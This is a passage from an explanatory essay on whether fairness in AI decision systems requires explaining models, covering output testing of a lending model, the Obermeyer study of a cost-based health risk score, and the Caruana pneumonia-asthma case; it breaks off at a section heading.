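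Even a reliable result doesn't settle what to do. In Durán and Jongsma's example, a system warns that a premature baby is likely to develop sepsis. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects and the baby may never get the infection. Both groups could trust the warning completely. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) focus on this gap between believing a result and being justified in acting on it, and still see reasons for fear. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the medical debate, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against every medical system that lacks an explanation.

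Overall accuracy is also a poor guide to fairness. The lender's model judges 80 of the 100 applicants correctly in each group. Yet it refuses creditworthy applicants more than twice as often in group B as in group A, because its mistakes in group B are mostly refusals. An output test for fairness therefore has to count each kind of mistake separately in each group.

### Examining a model and examining a person

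Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) that discrimination should be easier to prove when an algorithm is involved. A manager who rejects a woman may lie about his reasons or not know them, and he can't reliably say what he would have done had she been a man. His past decisions may not help much either. If a firm has hired ten people in five years and twenty qualifications might matter, a reviewer is unlikely to find a man and a woman with the same record. With a stored model, the reviewer can enter as many invented applicants as she likes and see the result for each.

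Kleinberg and colleagues accept that algorithms are opaque in the sense that there is no general way to work out what a program will do by reading its code, so people have to run it. But they think a reviewer can trace a disparity to its source without reading the code. They distinguish the "trainer", which builds a model from past data, from the "screener", the finished model that scores applicants. The screener follows mechanically from what people gave the trainer. Any discrimination in it must therefore come from the outcome they chose to predict, the inputs they made available, or how they carried out the training, including which past cases they used. The disparity that remains after accounting for these choices reflects differences between the groups that arose before anyone applied.

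A reviewer can check for tampering by training her own model on the same data, with the same inputs and target. If hers predicts the target much better than the firm's does, the firm either did careless work or interfered with its model.

All of this depends on firms keeping every component of a system, including the training data, and letting outsiders experiment with it. Without rules requiring this, Kleinberg and colleagues warn, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now. Their method also doesn't suit systems that retrain constantly, such as those that place online advertisements, because firms may not store enough to reconstruct the model that made a particular decision. A reviewer who knows the target, inputs and data also already has much of a design explanation. So although Kleinberg and colleagues argue that reviewers don't need to understand a model's inner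 logic, they ask for much more than its outputs.

### Why a list of inputs can mislead

Looking at which facts a model uses may seem safer. Gillis and Spiess, in *Big Data and Discrimination* (2019), tested this idea on simulated borrowers. They used real mortgage applications from the Boston area in 1990 but simulated the defaults. They trained models on 2,000 borrowers, with about 50 facts each, and applied them to 2,000 new borrowers.

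Removing race from the inputs left much of the difference in predicted default between white, black and Hispanic borrowers in place. Also removing the ten other inputs most closely correlated with race reduced the difference but did not eliminate it. A lender could truthfully show a reviewer a list of inputs with nothing suspicious on it and still charge the groups very different prices.

An input that looks suspicious may be harmless or even helpful. Gillis and Spiess suggest that credit scores may underrate minority borrowers who borrowed from finance companies instead of mainstream banks. A model that uses race as an input could learn to give the score less weight for minority borrowers, which would narrow the gap between groups.

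They also drew ten samples from the same simulated population and trained a model on each, using a method that selects a limited set of useful inputs. The selected inputs differed considerably between samples, but the three models whose predictions they plotted showed a similar pattern across racial groups. When many inputs carry overlapping information, models can use different inputs and still make much the same predictions. A reviewer who asked which inputs caused the disparity could therefore get a different answer from each model.

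Because the defaults were simulated, these findings don't measure discrimination by real lenders, but they do show that a correct list of inputs can be weak evidence about results. Gillis and Spiess conclude that discrimination law should put more weight on outcomes.

### An output test, step by step

A reviewer should first collect the final decisions, because staff don't always follow the model. In one experiment that Buijsman describes, people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews with help from a system that was right 86% of the time. They were right 53.9% of the time, slightly less often than people who had no help, largely because they kept their own answer in 72% of disagreements with the system. A reviewer who tested only the system would have learned little about the decisions people made with it.

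She then records each person's group and what happened later (for the lender, whether they repaid), and calculates the rates for each group. The share of good payers approved is 50/60 = 0.83 in group A and 25/40 = 0.63 in group B, a gap of 0.21 when calculated from the unrounded rates. A team from Google, the University of Chicago and the University of Texas at Austin proposed a test based on this kind of comparison, called "equality of opportunity". Digital Trends reported that the test covers a program's decisions, not how the program made them.

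Finally, she estimates how far chance could have affected the gap. Another 200 applicants from the same two groups would have given somewhat different figures. The usual approximation for the standard error, which is the typical size of that variation, is:

√(0.83 × 0.17/60 + 0.63 × 0.37/40) ≈ 0.09

A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, so here it runs from about 0.03 to 0.39. If she repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals she calculated this way would contain the true gap. The same method gives intervals for the other measures:

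| Measure | Gap (A minus B) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 0.30 | 0.17 to 0.43 |
| Share of good payers approved | 0.21 | 0.03 to 0.39 |
| Share of bad payers approved | 0.17 | 0.02 to 0.32 |
| Share of approved applicants who repay | 0.00 | −0.16 to 0.16 |

The reviewer has fairly good evidence that good payers in group B are worse off, but she can't tell whether the problem is trivial or enormous. The last row is also weak grounds for clearing the lender. Approved applicants in the two groups repay at the same rate in this sample, but the figures are compatible with a true difference of 16 percentage points in either direction.

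With 1,000 applicants in each group and the same rates, the interval for good payers would narrow to between 0.15 and 0.26. A smaller sample can miss real unfairness. If the true gap were 0.10, a reviewer with 100 applicants per group would fail to distinguish it from zero about four times out of five. The problem is worse for smaller groups. If only eight of the good payers in group B are women over 60, a single decision changes their approval rate by 12.5 percentage points.

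### Changing one fact at a time

In a paired test, a reviewer submits two cases that differ in only one attribute and compares the results. Kleinberg and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers sent employers in Boston and Chicago made-up CVs that were identical except for the applicant's name. CVs with white-sounding names got 50% more calls for interviews than those with African-American-sounding names.

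That result is strong evidence about employers in general, but it can't show that any one employer rejected a particular person because of race. A reviewer can run the test on a real applicant's file when the model is stored and gives the same answer each time.

Such tests can distinguish the debt model from the postcode model, even though their group rates were identical. If a reviewer changes only the applicants' addresses, so that those who live in the district are listed outside it and everyone else is listed inside it, the postcode model reverses all 100 of its decisions and the debt model reverses none.

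One weakness of paired tests, which Leben's critics raise, is that nobody can change an applicant's race and leave the rest of her life as it was. If a model has no field for race, the reviewer must change a proxy, such as a name or postcode. Kohler-Hausmann argues in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* that it is a mistake to define discrimination as the effect of changing the race of an otherwise identical person. If she is right, a paired test can still show that a model responds to a name, but reviewers shouldn't treat an unchanged output as proof that the model doesn't discriminate.

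The second weakness is that the tester must guess which inputs to change, which quickly gets harder as the number of inputs grows. A model with 200 inputs has 19,900 pairs of inputs that might matter in combination, and the tester must also choose which values to give them.

### The data a test needs

Reviewers often lack the data for these tests. US mortgage lenders must collect and report applicants' race, but Gillis and Spiess note that other kinds of lender don't have to. They propose "discrimination stress testing", modelled on the tests regulators use to check whether banks would survive a recession. Before a lender starts using a pricing rule, a regulator applies it to a population whose race the regulator already knows, so the lender never has to collect that information. If the regulator uses the same population for every lender, it can compare their rules directly, and if it keeps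 the exact data secret, lenders can't tune their rules to pass.

The same rule can pass a test of its outputs in one population and fail in another. Gillis and Spiess applied one rule to simulated borrowers from urban Suffolk County and to others from more rural areas around Boston. Predicted default differed considerably by race in the urban sample and very little in the rural one.

Reliable data on outcomes is harder to get than data on group membership. A real lender has no repayment records for the people it refused, so it can calculate only two rows of the table, the approval rates and the repayment rates of approved applicants. It could explain the difference in approval rates by saying that fewer people in group B would repay, and point out that the repayment rates are equal. It could not calculate the gap of 0.21 among good payers, which is the best evidence that good payers in group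 B are losing out.

Kleinberg and colleagues call this the selective labels problem. They imagine a hiring manager who feels threatened by very competent women and hires women only if they interview badly. If interviews partly predict later performance, the women he hires will perform worse on average than equally qualified women he turned away. A model trained on his staff would underrate women, but a reviewer who tested it on the same staff would find its predictions accurate. Researchers may be able to estimate some of the missing outcomes from natural experiments, such as when similar loan applicants happen to be assigned to strict or lenient officers.

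Even if the data include everyone, the recorded outcomes may be biased, like the ratings of job candidates in Suresh and Guttag's example. A model that predicts biased outcomes perfectly will pass a test that treats them as the truth. In the abstract of a talk posted as *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, Sharad Goel warns that developers must define and measure their targets carefully, and that satisfying a popular mathematical definition of fairness generally won't make up for a bad target.

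### Choosing a measure

Reviewers also have to decide which applicants count as comparable. If they compare only applicants with the same income, credit score and years in a job, they will not count any disparity that comes from those facts. Gillis and Spiess point out that the longer the list of such facts, the less disparity a test will find. If the list includes everything the model uses, the model will pass automatically.

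Comparing how often approved borrowers repay can mislead too. Suppose a lender approves everyone who is at least 50% likely to repay. In one group, half the approved borrowers are 90% likely to repay and half are 60% likely. In the other, all of them are 60% likely. On average, 75% of approved borrowers in the first group will repay, compared with 60% in the second, so a reviewer might think the lender used a lower threshold for the second group even though it was 50% for both.

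The reviewer can't avoid the choice by demanding equality on every measure. Four terms are enough to show why:

- p is the share of a group who would repay.
- TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of good payers whom the model approves.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of bad payers whom it approves.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of approved applicants who repay.

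In a group of N people, pN would repay, and the model approves TPR × pN of them. For each good payer it approves, it also approves (1 − PPV)/PPV bad payers. In group A, this is 10 bad payers for 50 good ones, or 0.2. The number of bad payers approved is therefore (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR × pN. Dividing by the total number of bad payers, (1 − p)N, gives:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

The formula reproduces the lender's figures:

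| Group | p/(1 − p) | (1 − PPV)/PPV | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60/0.40 = 1.50 | 0.17/0.83 = 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.40/0.60 = 0.67 | 0.17/0.83 = 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.08 |

Now suppose the lender improves its model until it approves 83% of good payers in group B as well, while 83% of approved applicants in both groups still repay. The last two terms on the right of the formula are then equal for the two groups, but the first term still differs. FPR is 0.11 in group B and remains 0.25 in group A, so a bad payer in group A is still more than twice as likely to get a loan. The lender could raise group B's FPR to 0.25 by approving more bad payers in that group, but then only 69% of approved applicants in group B would repay.

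The conflict disappears if the groups repay at the same rate, if the model never approves a bad payer, or if it approves no good payers, which would make it useless. Otherwise the lender has to give up equality on at least one of the three measures. Explaining the model wouldn't help, because the formula applies to any model, however simple. People have to decide which mistakes matter most, and that depends on how much a wrongful refusal harms an applicant and how much an unaffordable loan harms a borrower.

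### What is left of the claim

The evidential form of the claim fails for outcome fairness when reviewers know which groups people belong to, trust the recorded outcomes, have enough cases and can defend their choice of measure. They can then tell whether results are fair without knowing how the model works.

When the data are poor, explaining the model's inner workings often doesn't help much. A reviewer could understand every step of the lender's formula and still not know whether the people it refused would have repaid. She would learn more from how the lender chose its past borrowers and what it recorded as default. The evidential form is stronger when fairness depends on the model's reasons, because paired tests reveal only the reasons a reviewer thinks to look for.

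Output testing weakens the corrective form of the argument but doesn't refute it. The lender can adjust its thresholds and test again until the gap among good payers closes, whatever caused it. But if the model is poor at telling good payers from bad ones in group B, a lower threshold will let in more of both, and the lender will have to find the cause to do better. A table of approval rates also doesn't help an applicant whose file contains the wrong figure for her debts.

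Output testing doesn't rebut the procedural form of the argument, because better evidence about results can't fulfil a duty to give reasons. Gillis and Spiess's ten samples also support Lazar's worry about arbitrary choices between models. Gillis and Spiess acknowledge that chance may determine which model a lender gets, and models that disagree about some individuals could all pass the same output test.

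## The case for explaining a system's design and purpose instead of its inner workings

A reviewer who tests a system's outputs has to know what the system was meant to achieve, because a model can pass a test that uses the same flawed records it was trained on. Supporters of a middle view therefore want institutions to explain what a system is for, what they trained it to predict, why they chose that target and how well it meets its goal. They think the public can judge a system on this basis even if nobody can follow its calculations. Leslie also asks teams to justify their process, but he wants the outcomes explained as well.

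*The fallacy of inscrutability* (Kroll, 2018) argues that no computer system is wholly inscrutable. An organisation that deploys a system has judged it good enough for some purpose, so it must have had reasons, and others can ask for them. If they get no answer, Kroll blames the organisation's power to refuse more than the complexity of its technology. Aircraft systems are also complex, but their makers can still give strong guarantees of safety.

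He would ask who set the system's requirements and how, which alternatives they considered, and why they rejected them. If the system does harm, he would ask whether every alternative would have caused the same harm. He would also want evidence that the system meets its requirements in practice. In fields such as aviation, engineers already write documents called assurance cases, which set out this kind of evidence for a sceptical expert.

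For example, a credit model might learn that well-dressed borrowers repay more often, because people with higher incomes buy better clothes. An explanation of the model's output could accurately show an applicant that her coat had counted against her. Kroll thinks reviewers should have rejected the model long before that, since clothes don't make anyone creditworthy.

Kroll's claim that information about design decisions is always available seems too strong. He admits that some developers apply a learning method to whatever data they have without thinking about what the result should capture. He calls this malpractice, but a team that kept the model with the best test score may have no better reason for its choice. He also accepts that design information often doesn't reach the people who need it, so he wants reviewers to measure results too.

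### What an institution would have to publish

Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020), in *Transparency as design publicity*, turn this idea into a list of things to disclose. They imagine a stadium whose owners want to use face recognition to keep out terrorists. The owners and the vendor would have to provide four kinds of transparency:

- *Value transparency* covers the goal and its limits. The system should prevent attacks, treat people fairly and not disrupt matches too much.
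- *Translation transparency* covers how the vendor turned these aims into quantities. It might count admitting a terrorist as no worse than turning away an innocent fan, and define fairness as equal error rates across races and genders.
- *Performance transparency* covers the measured error rates, the test data, and the conditions in which the system works badly, such as poor light.
- *Consistency transparency* is proof that the owners apply the same rule to everyone. Loi and colleagues think technical methods can prove this even when the rule itself is too complex to read.

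A security expert could now object that admitting a terrorist is far worse than turning away a fan. She could not have learned about that design choice from an explanation of why the cameras stopped one particular person.

Loi and colleagues make a similar complaint about counterfactual explanations. A refused applicant who learns that a higher income would have got her the loan has to assume that income is a proper basis for the decision. These explanations can also make a fair system look unfair. If a lender used race to equalise its error rates between groups, a counterfactual would show that some applicants would have got a different decision had they been of another race. Under Leben's test, this would count against the lender.

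### A health score that predicted the wrong thing

The best evidence for the middle view comes from American hospitals. Many run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra appointments and help from dedicated nurses. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to choose patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one widely used commercial tool at a large academic hospital. By industry estimates, tools of this type score about 200 million people in the US each year.

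The tool used one year of a patient's insurance records, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, to produce a risk score for the next year. Its makers had deliberately left out race. The hospital automatically put patients with the top 3% of scores forward for the programme, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

The researchers first tested the system's outputs by comparing the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients with their medical records. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

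To estimate how many people this affected, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced the healthier white patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, and repeated this until the patients immediately on either side were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The tool looked fair when the researchers compared its scores with the next year's medical costs. At the median score, Black patients had costs of $5,147 and white patients had costs of $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. A reviewer who measured fairness by cost would have found little wrong.

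The researchers could explain both results because they knew the makers had trained the tool to predict a patient's total medical costs, as a stand-in for need. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less a year on average. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer people may still struggle to reach a clinic or take time off work. They also point to distrust of the health system and to how doctors treat Black patients.

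An invented example shows why better prediction would not have helped. Suppose hospitals spend $2,000 a year on each chronic illness of a white patient and $1,600 on each illness of a Black patient. A white patient with four illnesses costs $8,000, and so does a Black patient with five. A perfect predictor of cost must give them the same score. In general, if s is the amount spent per illness, patients with equal predicted costs differ in illness by the ratio:

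illnesses (Black) / illnesses (white) = s(white) / s(Black) = 2,000/1,600 = 1.25

A more accurate model of cost would only reproduce this ratio more exactly.

The researchers then changed the target. They trained three new models in the same way, without race as an input, and tested them on patients held back from training. The table describes the 3% of patients with the highest scores from each model.

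| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic illnesses | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Using illness instead of total costs to select patients nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group. That group then accounted for less of the hospital's spending but more of its patients' illness.

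### Why a list of inputs would not have shown the error

Testing the tool's outputs revealed the gap in health, and knowing how the tool was designed made it possible to explain the gap and identify a fix. Neither step required understanding how the tool weighed its inputs.

A list of inputs would have contained nothing about race and little that looked out of place in a medical tool. A ranking by influence might have put past costs near the top, but past costs are a reasonable sign of illness, so this would have been weak evidence of a fault. A hospital could also have truthfully told a patient that she scored low because she had seen few specialists the year before. The mistake was treating a prediction of spending as a measure of need, and an explanation of how the tool made that prediction would not have revealed it.

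However, the case also shows that disclosing the target isn't enough. Specialists already knew that such tools predicted costs. In 2016 the Society of Actuaries had compared how accurately ten of the most widely used ones, including this one, predicted them. Researchers had also known for at least two decades that less was spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs. Anyone who knew both facts could have suspected the problem, but showing how large it was required a comparison with patients' actual health. Readers of the design account needed knowledge of medicine, and data to test their suspicions.

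The doctors who made the final choices did little to correct the tool. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, the share would have been 18.3%. This difference was not statistically significant in the study's test. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised the share to 29.2%.

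The makers could reply that the programme was partly meant to save money, which makes cost a sensible target. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that it was a reasonable choice, but say that these programmes work mainly by preventing medical crises and increase some other costs, such as primary care. That favours avoidable costs or illness as the target. All these choices also depend on the assumption that the patients with the greatest needs benefit most from extra care, which the hospitals made and the study did not test. If that is wrong, the number of illnesses could be a poor target too. A design explanation can reveal such an assumption, but people need other evidence to decide whether it is true.

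### What has happened since

The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients across the country and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the tool's inputs and training process but changed its target to a mixture of health and cost. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They hoped to include such improvements in a future version.

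New York's health and financial regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group about the tool, Impact Pro. They told the company to show that the tool was not discriminatory or stop using it, according to FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*. Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* quotes their objection to "relying on historic spending", which was a complaint about the tool's prediction target. Wyden (2024), then chair of the Finance Committee, named the developer as Optum, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, in a statement for a US Senate hearing in February 2024.

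At that hearing, more than four years after the study, Obermeyer said it was unclear whether the algorithm was still on the market, according to KFF Health News' *The Health 202*. If the researcher who exposed the problem could not find this out, patients had little chance of doing so. This fits Kroll's point about power, since the obstacle was not technical.

Other researchers have looked for ways to catch a bad target earlier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care Datasets With Subgroup Learnability* (2025) uses a statistic called AEq to compare data from different groups. Among patients classed as high-risk by total costs, Black and white patients differed by 0.47 on this measure. The difference was indistinguishable from zero when the number of chronic illnesses was used to define high risk instead. Even with this better target,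 differences remained among lower-risk patients.

### What a design account offers one person

A design account describes a whole system, but someone refused a loan or a place in a programme usually wants to know about her own case. Loi and colleagues imagine a person who accepts that an algorithm is reasonable overall but asks, "why can't you make an exception for me?" They answer that exceptions would be unfair to everyone else. If a hospital uses a lottery to share out a scarce treatment, it cannot just give the treatment to the head physician's son. If it made an exception for everybody who wanted one, the lottery would no longer serve its purpose.

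They draw on the philosopher John Rawls, who held that people's shares of goods are just if they result from just institutions. By analogy, the lender's refusals are procedurally just if its model has a justified design and the lender applies it consistently, even when it refuses someone who would have repaid. Every imperfect model makes such mistakes. They add that an institution that retrains its model should announce and justify the change, because the same applicant could otherwise get a different answer from one month to the next without knowing why.

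This is a good reply to someone who wants special treatment. It is less convincing when the lender has the wrong figure for her debts, but she can have that error fixed without an explanation of the model. Kroll notes that US credit law and EU data protection law already give people rights to check or correct information about them, and a supporter of the middle view can endorse those rights.

The harder case is the woman in Buijsman's example, whose six months at home with a baby counted as if she had been unable to find work. A design account might tell her that the lender uses employment history to predict repayment, but it would not tell her how the model had treated those six months. Loi and colleagues would have her challenge the rule in public, but if the model is opaque, she may never learn that the rule exists.

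Kroll rejects an individual right to explanation as a remedy for opacity, partly because it doesn't address unfairness between groups. The hospital study supports him, since no patient could have discovered the gap from an explanation of her own score. But individual explanations may still help someone with a different complaint.

### Justifying a decision without explaining the model

Some philosophers would tell a loan applicant that a decision's cause differs from its justification, as Krishnan does, and they think she needs the justification. A lender could use a second program to draft reasons for each recommendation, whether or not the model had used them. A loan officer would check these reasons against the file and overrule the model if they were bad. The applicant could then argue about whether her circumstances justify a refusal, without needing to know which proxies the model relied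 on.

A reasonable explanation for a decision could hide discrimination. Suppose the model in effect requires a credit score of 700 from group B but only 660 from group A. When an applicant from group B with a score of 680 is rejected, the lender sends her a letter explaining that it requires 700. This is a sensible rule, and nothing in the letter would make her suspect discrimination.

Supporters of this view reply that regular audits would expose the contradiction, because applicants from group A with the same score got loans. They add, much as Lazar does, that people also judge human officials by their stated reasons. Judging by stated reasons is reasonable, but it depends on someone comparing many decisions, including approvals. The applicant can contest the reasons she was given, but she needs output testing to find out whether they applied to everyone.

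In *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, Robbins (2025) doubts that a post hoc explanation of the model would help her any more. He argues that such explanations of individual outputs have no ethical value, although they can be useful to scientists. If a system uses an unexpected feature of moles to detect skin cancer, for example, researchers can investigate that feature.

Robbins's argument depends on whether people can verify the output. When a system classifies a mole as cancerous, a doctor can take a biopsy, so he thinks an explanation would add nothing of ethical importance. That seems right for the moles the system flags. But doctors may not take biopsies of the moles it calls harmless, so if it misses more cancers on dark skin, the biopsies alone won't reveal this.

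Other outputs can't be verified at all. An employer never learns whether someone a hiring system rejected would have done better than its "best" candidate. People have to judge the selection by the criteria behind it, and a post hoc explanation can at most identify a criterion, not justify it. Robbins also doubts that it will identify the right one. He compares producing such an explanation to asking an outside committee to guess a hiring committee's reasons from the applications and the name of the person hired. The comparison goes a little too far, because a reviewer can change the input that the explanation identifies and run the model again, which she can't do with a committee.

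Robbins concludes that institutions should avoid black-box models when they need to interpret a decision. An interpretable model would help the mother in Buijsman's example see how her six months at home had counted. It would not have solved the hospitals' problem, because even a simple points score would have underrated Black patients' needs if its makers had trained it to predict spending.

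## The case that developers need domain knowledge

A developer who knew nothing about American medicine would have found nothing wrong with the algorithm in the Obermeyer study, even if it had been a simple points score. People who put domain knowledge first argue from cases like this, and they focus more on the developer than on the model.

An AI system learns patterns from past records. Some will still hold once the system is in use. Others exist only because of how an institution treated people or how its staff filled in forms, and they can do damage when the institution starts acting on them. The records don't show which patterns are which, and a developer who doesn't know the field has little else to go on except accuracy figures, so she will trust a harmful pattern as much as a sound one.

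### How asthma came to look protective

In the mid-1990s, a US research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), describe what happened. The most accurate model was a neural network. On one dataset it had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted inputs. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a random patient who died a higher risk than a random survivor, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.)

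The project also tried a less accurate method that produced readable rules. According to one of these rules, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients.

This was true in the records. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, so hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that fewer of them died than patients in general. Some invented figures show why this matters:

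| Pneumonia patients | Died after usual care | Would have died if sent home |
|---|---|---|
| With asthma | 8% | 25% |
| Without asthma | 11% | 14% |

A model trained on these records learns the first column, which for patients with asthma is P(death | usual care) = 0.08. To decide whom to send home, the hospital needs P(death | sent home) = 0.25. The records can't supply that figure, because hospitals sent hardly any of these patients home. If the hospital followed the model, it would turn away some of the people who most needed a bed.

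Testing the model on held-back patients would not expose the mistake, since those patients had the usual care too. If the developers corrected it by raising the predicted risk for asthma to 25%, the model could appear worse because it would fit the test records less well.

Something similar can happen to any group that an institution has treated differently. Suppose the lender used to give borrowers from one poor district a personal adviser, and they repaid well as a result. A model trained on their records would rate the district as safe, and the lender might then drop the advisers and keep making the loans.

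The researchers decided not to use the neural network on patients. They knew ways to fix the asthma problem, such as retraining the network without asthma patients, but they couldn't tell what else it had learned. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also get aggressive treatment, and the network might then recommend sending them home. They chose logistic regression instead. That model had also learned that asthma lowered the risk, but they could correct this by changing one number.

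### Who noticed the problem

Caruana (2017) says in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that "you don't need a background in medicine to question this rule". The developers found the rule odd and asked the doctors about it at the next project meeting. The doctors worked out the likely cause and added that people with asthma probably pay more attention to their breathing and get help sooner.

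A developer could become suspicious of the rule with only general knowledge, but needed medical knowledge to decide what to do about it. Without the doctors, they might have deleted it as a fluke or kept it because it was accurate.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of interpretable model on 9,847 patients from the project and tested it on another 4,352. It gives each of 46 facts about a patient its own score, adds scores for a few pairs of facts, and converts the total into a probability:

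log-odds of death = baseline + f(age) + f(asthma) + … + f(age, cancer) + …

Doctors can view each term as a graph and change it. With a baseline of −2.2, an average patient has a 10% risk of death. If the asthma term were −0.3 (an invented value), an otherwise average patient with asthma would have a risk of 1/(1 + e^2.5), or about 8%. Changing the term to +0.3 would raise that risk to 13%, and the predictions for everyone without asthma could stay the same.

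Making the model readable did not reduce its accuracy. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly better than two more opaque methods (0.846 and 0.849) and logistic regression (0.843). The model also revealed patterns that the original project had missed. A history of chest pain and chronic lung disease both appeared to lower the risk of death, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, got earlier and more aggressive care.

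People often cite this case as evidence against black boxes, but part of it is inferred. The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the asthma pattern because simpler models had learned it from the same data. A paired test that changed only the asthma entry could have checked this assumption, but their reason to suspect asthma came from the readable rules. Nobody thought to ask about chest pain until they saw it in a readable model.

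### Where knowledge of the field enters

*Understanding Artificial Intelligence Ethics and Safety* tells project teams to acquire "solid domain knowledge" of the setting in which a system will operate, partly because each sector has its own standards for what counts as an adequate explanation or justification. But it also recommends involving experts much earlier, when the team chooses its data, target and inputs.

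Misunderstanding the target variable does the most damage, because the whole model follows from it. In *Analysing and organising human communications for AI fairness assessment*, Dankloff, Skoric and colleagues (2024) interviewed a developer of a Dutch fraud-detection system who questioned whether a person the system correctly flags is "really a fraud" or was unable to fill in the forms properly. Someone who has helped people with those forms will have an idea of how often each happens, which a developer who sees only a column marked "fraud" will lack.

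Developers also need domain knowledge to interpret gaps in the data. In the pneumonia records, 91% of patients had a heart rate of zero, and no recorded values fell between 40 and 120. Staff had apparently considered every rate in that range normal and entered it as zero. A developer without this knowledge would guess that the zeros were missing values and might replace them with the average of the other readings, which would give patients with normal heart rates an average of abnormal ones.

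Some proxies are easy to miss because the input looks natural. Age is an obvious input to a model of pneumonia risk, and Caruana and colleagues found that the risk rose with age, as expected, but with a small jump at 67. They suggest that many patients had recently retired, which may have changed their health insurance and how readily they sought care. If so, part of the apparent effect of ageing is an effect of insurance, and a hospital might want to treat the two differently.

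Whether an input is legitimate depends on the system's purpose. Caruana points out that an insurer estimating how many patients will survive, and what their care will cost, should use the asthma pattern as it stands, because it wants to predict what happens under the usual care. A hospital must not use the pattern that way when deciding whom to admit. Nobody could have learned this from the model or its accuracy figures.

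He also advises against removing asthma, race or gender from the data, because other inputs could act as proxies, as wheezing could for asthma. He recommends keeping the sensitive variable, looking at what the model has learned from it, and editing that part of the model. This only works if somebody can tell which part of the learned pattern is unfair.

### What developers do with explanations

Explanation tools are supposed to help developers catch such problems. Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested this in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020). They trained models on 1994 US census data to predict who earned more than $50,000, and built in six common pitfalls that data scientists had described to them. For instance, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average in the data, as a developer might do to fill in missing values. The models then predicted high incomes unusually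 often at exactly that age.

Six data scientists at a large technology company examined graphs from an interpretable model similar to the pneumonia one, and five others examined SHAP explanations of a more complex model. On average, the eleven noticed 2.5 of the six problems. Only four noticed the problem with age, and only one noticed that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" were the same category. Yet they rated their confidence that they understood the graphs at 5.6 out of 7. One said about the spike at age 38, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it".

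The researchers then surveyed 197 data scientists and gave about half of them scrambled explanations, which presented the least important inputs as the most important. This group had less confidence in the model than those who saw the real explanations, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how ready they thought it was for use. About two thirds of all respondents rated it favourably for deployment. Fewer than 6% could accurately say what the scores meant in an explanation of a single prediction. One respondent approved of the model because it predicted a better chance of a high income for widowed people, reasoning that they were more likely to inherit.

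This is good evidence that explanations don't protect developers from unjustified trust. It is weaker evidence for domain knowledge, because the study measured people's experience with machine learning, not their knowledge of a field. Those with more experience were more sceptical. Doubting that incomes jump at 38 and fall back at 39 doesn't take expertise in labour economics. Most of the participants probably knew enough to be suspicious but didn't compare what they knew with what they saw. Kaur (2024) cites several other studies in which practitioners and lay people misused explanation tools or trusted them too much.

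Images are harder still to check, because pixels don't have names that might make a developer suspicious. *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for auditing medical AI devices, most of which are black boxes even to their developers. The method combines generative AI with physicians' judgement.

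*Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, a 2025 study of eye scans, describes an algorithm that makes small changes to a picture of a healthy retina until a classifier classifies it as diseased. The changes add signs of disease but preserve the patient's own pattern of blood vessels, and eye specialists found the results realistic. The study was not about fairness, but a reviewer could use such pictures to check whether a classifier is fair. If adding lesions changed the classification, a doctor would recognise a medical reason, but if making the picture slightly darker changed it, she would suspect that the classifier was responding to the camera or to the patient's colouring. A programmer who doesn't know what lesions look like couldn't make that distinction.

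### How much say experts get

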